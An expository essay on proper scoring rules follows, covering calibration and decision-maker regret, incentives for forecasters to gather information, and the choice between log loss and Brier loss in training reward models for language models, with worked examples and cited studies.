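The base rate is a weak benchmark for a user who sees many different forecasts. She may notice that it always rains when the forecast is 49.9 percent, and act on that. Swap regret measures how much she could have gained by choosing the best action for each forecast value in hindsight. This gain is large in the example with the tiny adjustments, because a user who learns which outcome follows each forecast value can predict every outcome.

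In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu turned swap regret into a measure of calibration. Their measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest average swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero if and only if the forecasts are calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that researchers call such a measure "actionable" because a low value limits the swap regret of every later user.

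*Proper Calibeating* proves that each user's regret against the best response to each forecast equals the calibration error under the scoring rule defined by her payoffs. Calibration is therefore both necessary and sufficient for eliminating this regret. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a different answer only because they use the base rate as their benchmark.

Brier calibration error bounds the calibration decision loss above and below. The Brier score is a proper rule with values between 0 and 1, so the loss, which is the worst case over all such rules, is at least the Brier calibration error. The slope argument for users with several actions shows that the loss is at most twice the average gap between forecast and frequency, which is at most twice the square root of the Brier calibration error. A Brier calibration error of 0.0025 therefore means a calibration decision loss between 0.0025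 and 0.10. The range is wide because the loss depends on whether all the errors can affect decisions at a single user's threshold.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives a tighter limit on the user's loss, the average gap without the factor of two, but its opening example contradicts this. A forecaster says 50.01 percent on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always does. A user gets 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who trusts the forecasts gets 0 every day, while someone who learned which forecast precedes rain would get 1. The loss is therefore 1, which exceeds the average gap of 0.5001, so the limit holds only with the factor of two.

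### Smooth calibration

The umbrella example also shows why some popular measures of calibration don't protect users. Machine-learning researchers often prefer measures that change little when the forecasts change little. One is the distance to calibration, which is the average distance between the forecasts and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster. Another is the smooth calibration error, which is always within a factor of two of that distance. In the example, forecasting 50 percent every day would be calibrated, so the distance to calibration is only 0.0001. But the user still makes the wrong decision every day, because even a tiny change in the forecast moves it across the threshold.

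Hartline and colleagues repair such forecasts by adding random noise. If the original distance to calibration is ε, the noisy forecasts have a calibration decision loss and an expected calibration error that are both on the order of √ε. A rough argument explains the square root. Noise of typical size s moves the forecasts away from the truth by about s, and it leaves two forecasts that differ by ε distinguishable to a degree of about ε/s. The sum s + ε/s is smallest when s = √ε. In the umbrella example, that means noise of about one percentage point, which makes 49.99 and 50.01 almost impossible to tell apart. Rounding to whole percentages would also merge those two forecasts, but it would still separate forecasts that lie just on either side of a rounding boundary.

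Hartline and colleagues prove that no way of adjusting the forecasts one by one can do better than order √ε. This limit matters because of the rates that forecasters can reach against an adversary, which the table gives as average errors per day after T days. The values in parentheses are for T = 10,000, and all entries ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Measure | Rate already achieved | Rate that nobody can beat |
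|---|---|---|
| U-calibration error | T^(−1/2) (0.010) | T^(−1/2) (0.010) |
| Calibration decision loss | T^(−1/2) (0.010) | T^(−1/2) (0.010) |
| Expected calibration error | Slightly better than T^(−1/3) (0.046) | T^(−0.456) (0.015) |
| Distance to calibration | T^(−1/2) (0.010) | T^(−2/3) (0.002) |

Even if a forecaster reached the best conceivable distance to calibration, T^(−2/3), adding noise would give a decision loss on the order of T^(−1/3). Hu and Wu's algorithm reaches T^(−1/2) directly, a fast rate that *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) attributes to there being only two outcomes. A forecaster who wants to protect unknown users should therefore minimize decision loss from the start rather than aim for smooth calibration and then add noise. Adding noise is still an easy option for someone who already has a finished model with nearly calibrated forecasts.

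### Replacing one forecaster with another

Calibration guarantees carry over from the Brier score to every bounded proper rule, but comparisons between forecasters do not. *Proper Calibeating* gives an example with ten days and two perfectly calibrated forecasters. The first predicts 20 percent on five days and 80 percent on the other five. The second predicts 50 percent on six days and 0 or 100 percent, always correctly, on the other four. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first is slightly better under the spherical score, which emphasizes thresholds near 0.5. Plotting the average loss at each threshold shows that users with thresholds between one third and two thirds do better with the first forecaster, and everyone else does better with the second.

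*Proper Calibeating* builds on its authors' earlier idea of "calibeating", in which a new forecaster beats an old one by at least the old one's calibration error. In the ten-day example, the second forecaster does this under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. The paper shows that a new forecaster can do it under every bounded proper rule at once by meeting a stronger condition, which is that its forecasts are calibrated within every combination of old and new forecast. For example, on the days when the old forecaster says 20 percent and the new one says 50 percent, it must rain half the time. In the ten-day example it never rains on those days, so a user who saw both forecasts could do better than one who saw only the new ones.

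A forecaster can meet the condition by running a separate calibration procedure for each value of the old forecast. The paper proves that the condition holds exactly when every user with bounded payoffs has no regret when acting on the new forecasts and would gain nothing in the long run by also consulting the old ones. A developer who replaces one version of a model with another could use the condition as a test. If the new version fails, some users have a reason to keep the old one. The result does not cover the log score, because its losses are unbounded.

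### When the quality of the data is unknown

Robustness can also mean protection against unreliable data, which is a different problem from not knowing the users or what information a forecaster has. Che and colleagues study someone who must decide between two states from n signals without knowing how accurate the signals are. The scoring rule is fixed, and she picks beliefs that minimize her worst-case regret relative to someone who knows the accuracy.

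In the main example, both states are equally likely beforehand and regret is squared error. After one signal, an agent should believe the state it points to with probability 3/4. The right belief would be 1/2 if the signal were useless and 1 if it were perfect, so the agent is off by 1/4 either way. With n signals, where n is large, the worst case is that the signals are useless a little over half the time and otherwise have an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.8/√n. Signals in this worst case get weaker as the sample grows, so worst-case regret never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

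If the accuracy is in fact fixed and better than chance, she learns the truth, but slowly. After n signals, her expected squared error shrinks like exp(−k√n) for some constant k, whereas the error of someone who knows the accuracy shrinks at least as fast as exp(−k′n). Che and colleagues call this gap the price of robustness. To double the exponent, she needs four times as many signals, while someone who knows the accuracy needs at most twice as many.

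The paper extends the 1/√n pattern and the lasting regret to any strictly proper scoring rule with a bounded divergence. This assumption excludes the KL divergence, even though the paper uses it as a leading example. Since the pattern is the same for every rule it covers, the result gives no reason to prefer the Brier score or the log score.

### Unknown thresholds and unknown stakes

The choice between the two scores depends on what limits the users' costs. The table gives the largest regret that any user can have with each of the two models for the patients with a 10 percent chance of malignancy, under three assumptions about costs.

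| Assumption | Model A (1%) | Model B (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two costs add up to 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| A miss costs everyone 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| A false alarm costs everyone 1 | 9 | 0.60 |

If the developer knows only that the costs add up to 1, the Brier score is the natural choice. Its divergence depends only on the distance between forecast and truth, which equals the worst-off user's loss. It correctly ranks model A above model B. The log score ranks model B higher because it penalizes model A for harm to users with low thresholds and high stakes, whom the assumption rules out.

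If false alarms do about the same harm to every user but a miss could do unlimited harm, the log score is the better choice, and it correctly ranks model B higher. With thresholds spread evenly under this assumption, the total regret is 0.140 for model A and 0.058 for model B. These users account for most of the KL divergence of both models. If misses do a fixed amount of harm instead, high forecasts can do unlimited harm. The log score also protects against those, but the forecasts in this example are low enough that model A remains safer.

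Neither score protects every user when the loss from a miss can be arbitrarily large. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and the forecast q is below the true probability p, the worst-off user's regret is the relative error (p − q)/q, which can be huge when q is tiny. To protect these users, a developer can raise every forecast below some level, such as 1 percent, to that level. No user's regret is then more than 100 times the distance between forecast and truth, so the root-mean-square bound applies again with a factor of 100. Users with thresholds below 1 percent will always act, and they lose at most 1 each time they act needlessly.

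## Choosing a score when the forecaster's information is unknown

A designer may also not know the forecaster's type, meaning what the forecaster could learn about the event and how far it would move her belief. A strictly proper rule gives her a reason to report what she believes, but it may not give her enough reason to learn more. If a clinic pays someone to estimate the chance that a lesion is malignant, she can honestly report the base rate without looking at the photograph.

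Economists therefore look for the proper rule that makes finding out most worthwhile. In this section scores are rewards, so higher is better.

### The gain from becoming informed

Call the forecaster's belief before any research her prior and her belief afterwards her posterior. Let F(p) be the expected reward of someone who believes p and reports it. If the reward is 1 − (q − y)², the Brier score turned into a payment and usually called the quadratic rule, then F(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). This is Savage's arch turned upside down, and F is convex for every proper rule. The forecaster's gain from research is

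average of F(posterior) − F(prior).

The forecaster's possible posteriors average out to her prior, because she cannot expect the evidence to push her in a particular direction. She would gain nothing from the evidence if F were a straight line over the range of her posteriors, and she gains more the more F bends there.

Suppose a forecaster's prior is 0.5 and research will move her to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is 0.75 without research and 0.76 with it, whichever way the evidence points. The gain under this rule always equals the variance of the posterior, which here is 0.1², or 0.01. If the largest possible reward is $100, the research is worth $1 to her, and she will skip it if it costs her $5 of her time.

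The amount of bending at c is the threshold weight w(c), so the gain also equals the users' savings from the research, weighted by w(c) and summed over all thresholds. The research changes decisions only for users with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. If a user's two costs add to 1, the saving is 0.05 at a threshold of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0.4 and 0.6. With the quadratic rule's weight of 2, the weighted savings total 0.01.

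### The best rule for a known prior

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper rule with the largest gain when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the designer could increase the gain indefinitely by scaling up the payments.

If the designer knows the prior, the best F is V-shaped, with two straight lines that meet at the prior. Any other F can be replaced by straight lines from its height at the prior to its heights at 0 and 1. These lines lie on or above the old curve and touch it at the prior, so the average rise is at least as large. They are also no steeper at the ends than the old curve, so the payments stay within bounds.

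Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes out the payments. For a prior of 20 percent they are:

| Report | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20% or below | 0 | 1 |

The best rule puts all its weight on one threshold, the prior. When the prior is 20 percent, the scores match the losses of a single user who loses 1 from a miss and 0.25 from a false alarm, and so has a threshold of 20 percent. A forecaster who has learned nothing expects a score of 0.8 whether they report above or below that threshold. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) use a version of the rule to grade students' reviews of each other's homework, and interpret a report equal to the prior as "I don't know".

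With a prior of 0.5, the V-shaped rule gives a score of 1 for picking the correct side and 0 otherwise. The forecaster whose research would move her forecast to 0.4 or 0.6 expects a score of 0.5 without research and 0.6 with it. Her gain is 0.1, ten times her gain under the quadratic rule, so she will now do the $5 of work.

This ratio can be arbitrarily large. If research moves her only to 0.49 or 0.51, the V-shaped rule's gain is 0.01 and the quadratic rule's is 0.0001. But Li and colleagues also prove that the quadratic rule's gain is at least the best possible gain times the standard deviation of the posterior, so it is far below the best possible gain only when the forecaster learns little. If research would reveal the outcome, the V-shaped rule's gain is 0.5 and the quadratic rule's is 0.25.

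The V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects the same score from reporting 0.99. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this and barely reduces the gain. A mixture with 1 percent of the quadratic rule still has a gain of 0.0991. However, the incentive to report 0.6 instead of 0.99 is then only 0.0015, which a careless forecaster might well ignore.

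Averaging scores over several questions, as is usual, can also weaken the incentive. Li and colleagues studied this problem in peer grading, where a student judges homework on several criteria. Suppose there are ten criteria, each with a prior of 0.5, and reading the homework has a 1 in 10 chance of settling each one and otherwise teaches the student nothing about it. If the score averages the best rule for each criterion, reading raises the student's expected score by 0.05. If the score counts only the criterion on which the student expects to do best, reading raises it by 0.33, because reading will probably settle at least one criterion.

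### When the designer does not know the prior

The V-shaped rule can give the forecaster no incentive to do research if the designer gets her prior wrong. Suppose the lines meet at 0.5, but her prior is 0.7 and research would move her to 0.6 or 0.8. She will report "above 0.5" whatever she finds, so research doesn't raise her expected score. Under the quadratic rule, it would still raise her expected score by 0.01.

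Smaller errors in the prior also reduce the forecaster's gain. If her prior is 0.5, her posteriors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the score's lines meet at 0.55, her gain falls from 0.1 to 0.045. Li and colleagues prove that an error of ε in the prior lowers the gain by at most 3ε, and they suggest estimating the prior from past cases. This works well when the possible gain is large compared with the error. Here the error is 0.05, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.15, which is more than the whole gain.

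A designer might therefore want one rule for all priors. For each value of c, Li and colleagues consider all the situations in which a designer who knew the prior could offer a gain of c. Across these situations, the quadratic rule's smallest gain is c², and no single rule with payments between 0 and 1 can guarantee a gain of more than 32c². The quadratic rule is thus within a constant factor of the best rule chosen without knowing the prior, although both can be far worse than a rule chosen with knowledge of the prior.

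The proof relies on the fact that if all payments lie between 0 and 1, the threshold weights total at most 2. The quadratic rule uses the full 2 and spreads it evenly. If the range of probabilities is divided into ten equal intervals, at least one interval has a weight of 0.2 or less under any rule. A forecaster whose prior is in the middle of that interval and whose posteriors are at its two ends gains at most 0.005. A designer who knew her prior could have offered her a gain of at least 0.025. The ratio between these two gains grows as the intervals narrow.

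The factor of 32 is larger than necessary. When c is small, averaging over all possible priors instead of picking out one interval lowers it to about 2.

Even so, the theorem is weak support for the quadratic rule in particular. Chen and Yu (2021) note in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that the constant-factor result holds for any strongly convex F, which for yes-or-no events means any rule whose weight never drops below some positive number. The spherical score meets that condition and has bounded payments. The result excludes the log score because its payments have no lower limit.

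### Max-min rules for a collection of forecasters

Chen and Yu assume that the designer knows a collection of possible "information structures", each consisting of a prior and the posteriors that research could lead to. They choose the rule that maximizes the smallest gain in the collection. They also relax the limit on payments by requiring only that an honest forecaster's expected payment lie between 0 and 1, whatever she believes. Individual payments may fall outside that range.

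This change allows the log score, rescaled to pay 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An honest forecaster never expects to lose money, but she owes 5.6 if an event she gave a 1 percent probability happens, so the designer must be able to collect such fines.

The table compares several rules under Chen and Yu's limit. The designer does not know which of two forecasters she is dealing with.

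| Rule | Gain if prior is 50%, posteriors 40% or 60% | Gain if prior is 70%, posteriors 60% or 80% |
|---|---|---|
| V-shaped at 50% | 0.200 | 0 |
| V-shaped at 70% | 0 | 0.238 |
| Bends at both 50% and 70% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Quadratic | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log | 0.029 | 0.035 |

The max-min choice is the rule with two bends, which divides the weight between the two priors and guarantees three times as much as the quadratic rule. For any finite collection, Chen and Yu find an optimal rule by linear programming. The unknowns are the heights and slopes of F at each prior, each posterior and the two ends, and the constraints keep F convex and within bounds. The resulting F is made of straight pieces.

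The quadratic rule is never the only solution to this problem, for any number of forecasters. If it guarantees everyone a positive gain of δ, no forecaster can have a prior so close to 0 that F is within δ of its maximum, because she would have too little left to gain. The designer can therefore replace that end of the curve with a straight line without reducing anyone's gain. Chen and Yu say the same argument extends to every strictly convex F, including the one for the log score.

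### When the log or quadratic rule is optimal

The familiar rules come out on top when the forecaster can keep collecting evidence, and each new piece moves her belief only slightly. Her gain from one more piece is then approximately

½ · w(prior) · variance of the posterior.

All these gains shrink toward zero, so Chen and Yu compare rules by the ratio of their guaranteed gains. They consider only rules with a smooth F, which excludes V-shaped rules.

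In one case, the designer knows only that the variance is at least some small amount, whatever the prior. The forecaster whose prior has the smallest weight then has the least to gain. Since the total weight is limited, the designer does best to spread it evenly. As the minimum variance shrinks to zero, the quadratic rule becomes the unique optimum.

In the other case, the forecaster estimates the chance that a coin lands heads. She starts with every bias equally likely, and after n flips decides whether to pay for another. If her current estimate is θ, her estimate after the next flip has variance θ(1 − θ)/(n + 3)², so a flip moves an estimate near 0 or 1 much less, on average, than one near 0.5. To give her the same incentive to buy another flip whatever her estimate, the score's weight at θ has to be proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is the weight of the log score.

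For large n, the log score offers a gain of 0.72/(n + 3)² at every estimate. The quadratic rule offers 1/(n + 3)² at 50 percent but only 0.04/(n + 3)² at 1 percent, where the forecaster would soon stop flipping. Chen and Yu prove that the log score is the unique optimum here if the estimates stay far enough from 0 and 1, given the number of flips. For events with more than two outcomes, they prove only that it beats rules that remain smooth all the way to the boundary, including the quadratic and spherical rules.

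This supports the log score when forecasters learn by counting cases of a rare event, but the argument also assumes that they are willing to risk large penalties and that rules with sharp bends are excluded. Other assumptions lead to different results. Li and colleagues describe a model by Osband (1989) whose extra constraints make the quadratic rule optimal, and one by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) that ranks rules by how accurate forecasts become as samples get cheaper.

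### Why this does not settle the choice for unknown users

A rule that is best for encouraging research can be a poor measure of how well forecasts serve users. The V-shaped rule encourages research so well because it depends on only one threshold, the point where its lines meet. Suppose that point is 0.5 and a forecaster who believes 0.6 reports 0.99. A user with a threshold of 0.8 who trusts her will act when he should not, and her score will not reflect his loss.

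Limits on payment have no counterpart in evaluation, where multiplying a metric by ten changes no ranking. When the score is a payment, multiplying it by ten makes the research ten times as attractive. The V-shaped rule's advantage is that it needs a smaller maximum payment to create the same incentive. It creates a $10 incentive with a maximum of $100, whereas the quadratic rule needs a maximum of $1,000.

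The two problems Wu compares also differ in what is unknown. Both search the same set of bounded proper rules for a maximum. In the first, the designer picks the rule that gives the forecaster the largest gain from research. In the second, the maximum is the calibration decision loss, the largest loss that any user could suffer by trusting miscalibrated forecasts. The rule in this second problem represents a user the designer cannot choose, so the maximum gives her the worst-case loss, not a score to adopt.

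The same rule solves both problems if its weights match the users' actual thresholds and stakes. The forecaster's gain then equals the users' total savings, so she does the research exactly when it is worth more to them than it costs her. The V-shaped rule can pay for research that costs more than it saves users. In the example with a prior of 0.5 and posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, it offers her 0.1 for information that saves users an average of 0.005, if their thresholds are spread evenly and each user's costs add up to 1. The designer would have to know the users' thresholds to decide how much research is worth buying.

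## Log loss and squared loss in reward-model training

Developers almost always train reward models with log loss. Squared loss (the Brier score) is also proper, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, the two lead to the same predictions. They differ most on pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label, which log loss penalizes more heavily. Sometimes the model is wrong about such a pair and sometimes the annotator is, so the better choice depends partly on which happens more often.

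### The Bradley-Terry loss is a log score

Each training example has a prompt, two responses and an annotator's choice between them. Let d be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, and let s = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley-Terry model's probability that the annotator picks A.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each choice. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum in which each pair contributes −ln s if the annotator picked A and −ln(1 − s) if B. Each term is the log score of the forecast s. Most papers write the term as −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. The two forms are equal because 1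 − σ(d) = σ(−d).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Only these differences enter the loss, so adding 5 to every reward does not change it. A single reward is therefore not a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that anyone who wants to block unsafe responses or send hard questions to a stronger model needs an extra calibration step to turn rewards into probabilities.

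Someone who only wants the better of two responses applies a threshold of 50 percent to the forecast s, while an engineer who keeps only the pairs with confident forecasts might use 90 percent. Counting only thresholds between 1 and 99 percent, the Brier score puts 20 percent of its weight on those from 40 to 60 percent, and the log score puts 9 percent there. If most users only want to know which response is better, the Brier score is closer to what they need.

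### Confident disagreements

Training changes d in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a proper rule with threshold weight w, the slope with respect to s is (s − y) · w(s), where y is 1 if the annotator picked A and 0 otherwise. Since s itself changes with d at the rate s(1 − s), the slope with respect to d is

(s − y) · w(s) · s(1 − s).

The log score's weight is 1/(s(1 − s)), which cancels the factor s(1 − s) and leaves a slope of s − y. The Brier score's weight is 2, so its slope is 2(s − y)s(1 − s). The table gives both slopes for the case where the annotator picked B.

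| Reward difference in favor of A | Predicted chance of A | Log slope | Brier slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.98 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.0007 |

Under the log score, the size of the gradient with respect to the reward difference grows as the model becomes more confident in the rejected response, and levels off at 1. Under the Brier score, it peaks at 0.30, when the model gives the rejected response a probability of two thirds, and then shrinks toward zero. When the model favors the rejected response by a reward difference of 8, the Brier gradient is about as small as when the model favors the preferred response by 4.

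This makes the Brier score slow to correct confident mistakes. Suppose the reward difference d is 8, every label marks B as better, and gradient descent acts directly on d with a step size of 1. Then d falls below zero after 9 steps with the log score, but only after about 1,500 with the Brier score. In a real network the pairs share parameters, so training on other pairs might correct the mistake sooner, but the pair itself contributes very little to the correction.

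The delay could matter when developers fine-tune an existing reward model to remove a bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, is biased toward responses that state high confidence. They appended random statements of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, to responses from the benchmark RewardBench. Without these statements, ArmoRM scored the better response higher in 2,737 of 2,968 pairs. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence, it did so in only 1,198 of 2,952. When both responses were copies of the same bad answer, it usually gave the higher score to the one that stated more confidence (2,598 times against 374).

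Leng and colleagues fine-tuned their own reward models with the log score, using new training pairs they built to favor high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Models trained with the Brier score could learn the same preference, but they would learn most slowly from the pairs where their bias was strongest.

### Mislabelled pairs

The same weak pull is an advantage when the annotator clicked the wrong button. Suppose a reward model multiplies each response's quality rating by a number k, its only learned parameter. The true value of k is 1. Half of the training pairs differ by 1 rating point and half by 8, and 5 percent of labels are flipped by accident.

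| | True preference | Share of labels | Log-score fit (k = 0.41) | Brier fit (k = 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better by 1 point | 73% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Better by 8 points | 99.97% | 95% | 96% | 99.9% |

The log score heavily penalizes a forecast of 99.97 percent when 5 percent of the labels contradict it, so training with it lowers k until the model fits the easy pairs. The model then predicts the close pairs badly. A model trained with the Brier score is much less affected by the flipped labels on the easy pairs, and it fits the close ones.

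But the training data would look the same if 5 percent of annotators really did prefer the response with the much lower rating. The Brier fit would then be overconfident on the easy pairs, and an engineer who kept only pairs with a confidence above 98 percent would keep pairs that should have been dropped. The log-score fit would be nearly right on the easy pairs, though still bad on the close ones. A developer would have to check which situation is the real one, for example by asking the same annotators again.

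The Brier score's resistance to flipped labels also depends on the model being too simple. If this model could learn a separate reward difference for each kind of pair, both losses would give 71 and 95 percent. For pairs with the same prediction s, the Brier slope is the log slope times 2s(1 − s), so both slopes reach zero when s equals the share of labels it predicts.

If annotators flip a fraction e of their labels at random and the true preference rate is p, that share is

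e + (1 − 2e)p.

With e = 0.1 and p = 0.95, both losses lead to a forecast of 0.86. A developer who knows e can then solve for p, but switching from one proper rule to the other does not remove the noise.

### Majority labels and unanimous labels

How a dataset records disagreement can matter more than the loss. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that datasets typically collapse several annotators' votes into one majority label. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer response A and each pair gets five votes. A will win the majority 68 percent of the time, so a calibrated model trained on these labels gives A a 68 percent chance, which is correct for the majority label but too high for the next person's preference.

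Keeping the vote shares avoids this. If a share v of the votes went to A, the log score becomes −v ln s − (1 − v) ln(1 − s). *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses this form. The Brier score becomes (s − v)², which differs from the average score over the individual votes only by a constant. Both are lowest at s = v.

If every label for a pair is A, the best forecast for A is 100 percent, which the logistic function reaches only at an infinite reward difference. Training with either loss therefore keeps increasing the difference, but log loss does so faster. Starting from zero, 10,000 gradient steps of size 1 on a single difference raise it to 9.2 with log loss and 5.3 with squared loss.

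Such pairs are common because many datasets have only one label per pair, and a network that memorizes its training data treats each label as unanimous. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse distinctions, such as which format to use. Reward differences can then grow very large without the model learning to recognize subtle errors.

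The size of the reward differences matters when developers use the rewards for reinforcement learning. They usually train a language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^d, where d is A's reward minus B's. A difference of 9.2 multiplies the odds by about 10,000, and a difference of 5.3 by about 200. In practice, developers limit this effect by stopping early, penalizing large rewards or increasing the weight of the KL penalty.

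*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the log score but changes the reward model, which gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The predicted preference for response A over response B is the probability that A's rating is higher than B's. When the labels are unanimous, training can only move the two ratings to opposite ends of the scale.

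### Other preference losses

Some popular alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss are not proper scoring rules. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several of them as possible improvements. Hinge loss, for example, is above zero only when the chosen response's reward fails to exceed the rejected response's by a set margin. If that margin is 1, the expected hinge loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1 whether 60 or 95 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B, so the preference rate cannot be recovered from the reward difference.

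Focal loss, which *Skywork-Reward* also tried, multiplies the log score by a power of the model's error to concentrate training on hard pairs. When the true rate is 90 percent, the usual form, with an exponent of 2, is lowest at a forecast of 69 percent. A model can still learn from either loss which response is better, but neither gives probabilities that an engineer could use directly at a 90 percent threshold.

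A squared loss on the reward margin is different from a Brier score on the Bradley-Terry probability, though the two are easy to confuse. The best-known method that uses a squared loss on the margin is identity preference optimization (IPO; Azar et al., 2023), which trains the language model itself. Its loss is (h − m)², where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, and m is a target that shrinks as the KL penalty gets stronger.

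If a share p of annotators picks A, the average loss is lowest when the margin in favor of A is (2p − 1)m. Unanimous labels give a margin of m, which is finite. We can also rewrite the loss as

(h − m)² = 4m² · (1 − q)², where q = (1 + h/m)/2.

IPO's loss is the Brier score of a forecast q, up to a constant, but IPO converts margins to probabilities with a linear function instead of the logistic function.

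IPO's straight-line formula for turning rewards into probabilities removes squared loss's resistance to flipped labels. With m = 1, the loss has a slope of 18 when a label contradicts a margin of 8, compared with 2 at a margin of 0. With a Brier score on the logistic probability, the slope for the same contradicting label would be close to zero. The straight line can also give values of q above 1, in which case IPO pulls the margin back toward m even when the label agrees with it. Squared loss therefore doesn't always resist label noise, because the formula that turns rewards into probabilities matters as much as the score.

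### Savage's proper losses and preference optimization

IPO is a variation on direct preference optimization (DPO), which also skips the separate reward model. DPO uses the solution to the reinforcement-learning problem with the KL penalty, in which the best model multiplies the odds of A against B by e^d. DPO puts d, the logarithm of that factor, into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward difference, and trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

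Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DPO Unchained* that DPO's main components all come from the log score. Its loss is the log score, and its penalty, the KL divergence, is the log score's divergence. The logistic function is the conversion that suits the log score, in that it makes the loss's slope exactly s − y. Savage's theory covers every proper loss, so Zhou and colleagues ask whether each component could come from a different proper loss.

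In this framework, a developer can choose one proper loss for the penalty, another for the labels, and a separate model of how people choose. Any valid combination of the two losses is compatible with any choice model in the framework, including models in which annotators may decline to choose. The result also covers losses that are not convex, such as the Brier score, whose slope with respect to the reward difference rises and then falls.

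A developer who replaces the log score with the Brier score therefore keeps DPO's theoretical justification. But the theorem only establishes which combinations are coherent, not which train better models, and Zhou and colleagues describe their experiment as a toy.

Replacing the penalty would be a much bigger change than replacing the loss on labels. With the KL penalty, a response's implied reward is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant. With a squared-distance penalty, it is twice the difference between the two probabilities, plus a constant. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the implied reward rises by 6.9 with the KL penalty and by 0.002 with the squared penalty. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so most changes to a language model would barely affect a squared penalty.

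### The missing comparison

A direct test would train the same reward model on the same pairs twice, once with log loss and once with squared loss, and compare the predictions on new pairs. It would also need to vary the share of flipped labels, because flipped labels should affect the two losses differently. Such a test is hard to find, although several experiments come close.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with a log loss on preferences and a squared loss on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Adding the squared loss made the reward model harder to exploit in their tests on unfamiliar prompts. But it also added information from the ratings, so the result is weak evidence about which loss is better for preferences.

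Halpern and colleagues used squared error to train reward models on vote shares because it fits into their method for combining several models, and they mention that cross-entropy would also work. The case for the Brier score in ordinary reward-model training therefore depends on the gradient argument. According to that argument, the Brier score should help when many labels are accidental errors and the model is too simple to fit every pair, and hurt when the model begins with confident mistakes.

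### Calibration on RewardBench 2

The log score rewards calibrated forecasts, but trained reward models may still be miscalibrated on new data. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used the five categories in which each prompt has four responses, one of them correct, and left out the sixth, "Ties", because it allows several correct responses.

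Thies and colleagues converted the four rewards into four probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The probability that a response is the best of the four is e^r, where r is its reward, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. They then pooled the probabilities for all responses and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins of equal width.

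The models with lower ECE also tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest with the overall leaderboard score, though still imperfect. Among the categories, it was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and weakest for Math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in math because a small error can completely ruin an answer.

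The metric does not guarantee this correlation, since a model that assigned every response a probability of 25 percent would have an ECE of zero.

However, the appendix prints the conversion without the exponentials, dividing each raw reward by the sum of the four. That formula would make the probabilities meaningless, because they would change when the same constant is added to every reward, which makes no difference in a Bradley-Terry model. For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, it gives the first response a probability of 50 percent, but adding 10 to every reward lowers this to 27 percent. With exponentials, the probability is 53 percent in both cases. The printed formula may be a slip, since the paper takes exponentials of a model's outputs elsewhere.

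Even with the right formula, the test measures something other than what the loss trained. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 75 percent of annotators will prefer the better of two responses. It will look underconfident on a benchmark that always counts the better response as correct. Going from pairs to four options also assumes that pairwise preferences determine how often each option is ranked first. In an example based on one by Thies and colleagues, annotators split evenly on every pair among A, B and C, but 5 in 12 rank A first, 5 in 12 rank C first and only 2 in 12 rank B first, because most rank B second. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts every pairwise split correctly will still give each response a one-in-three chance of being ranked first.

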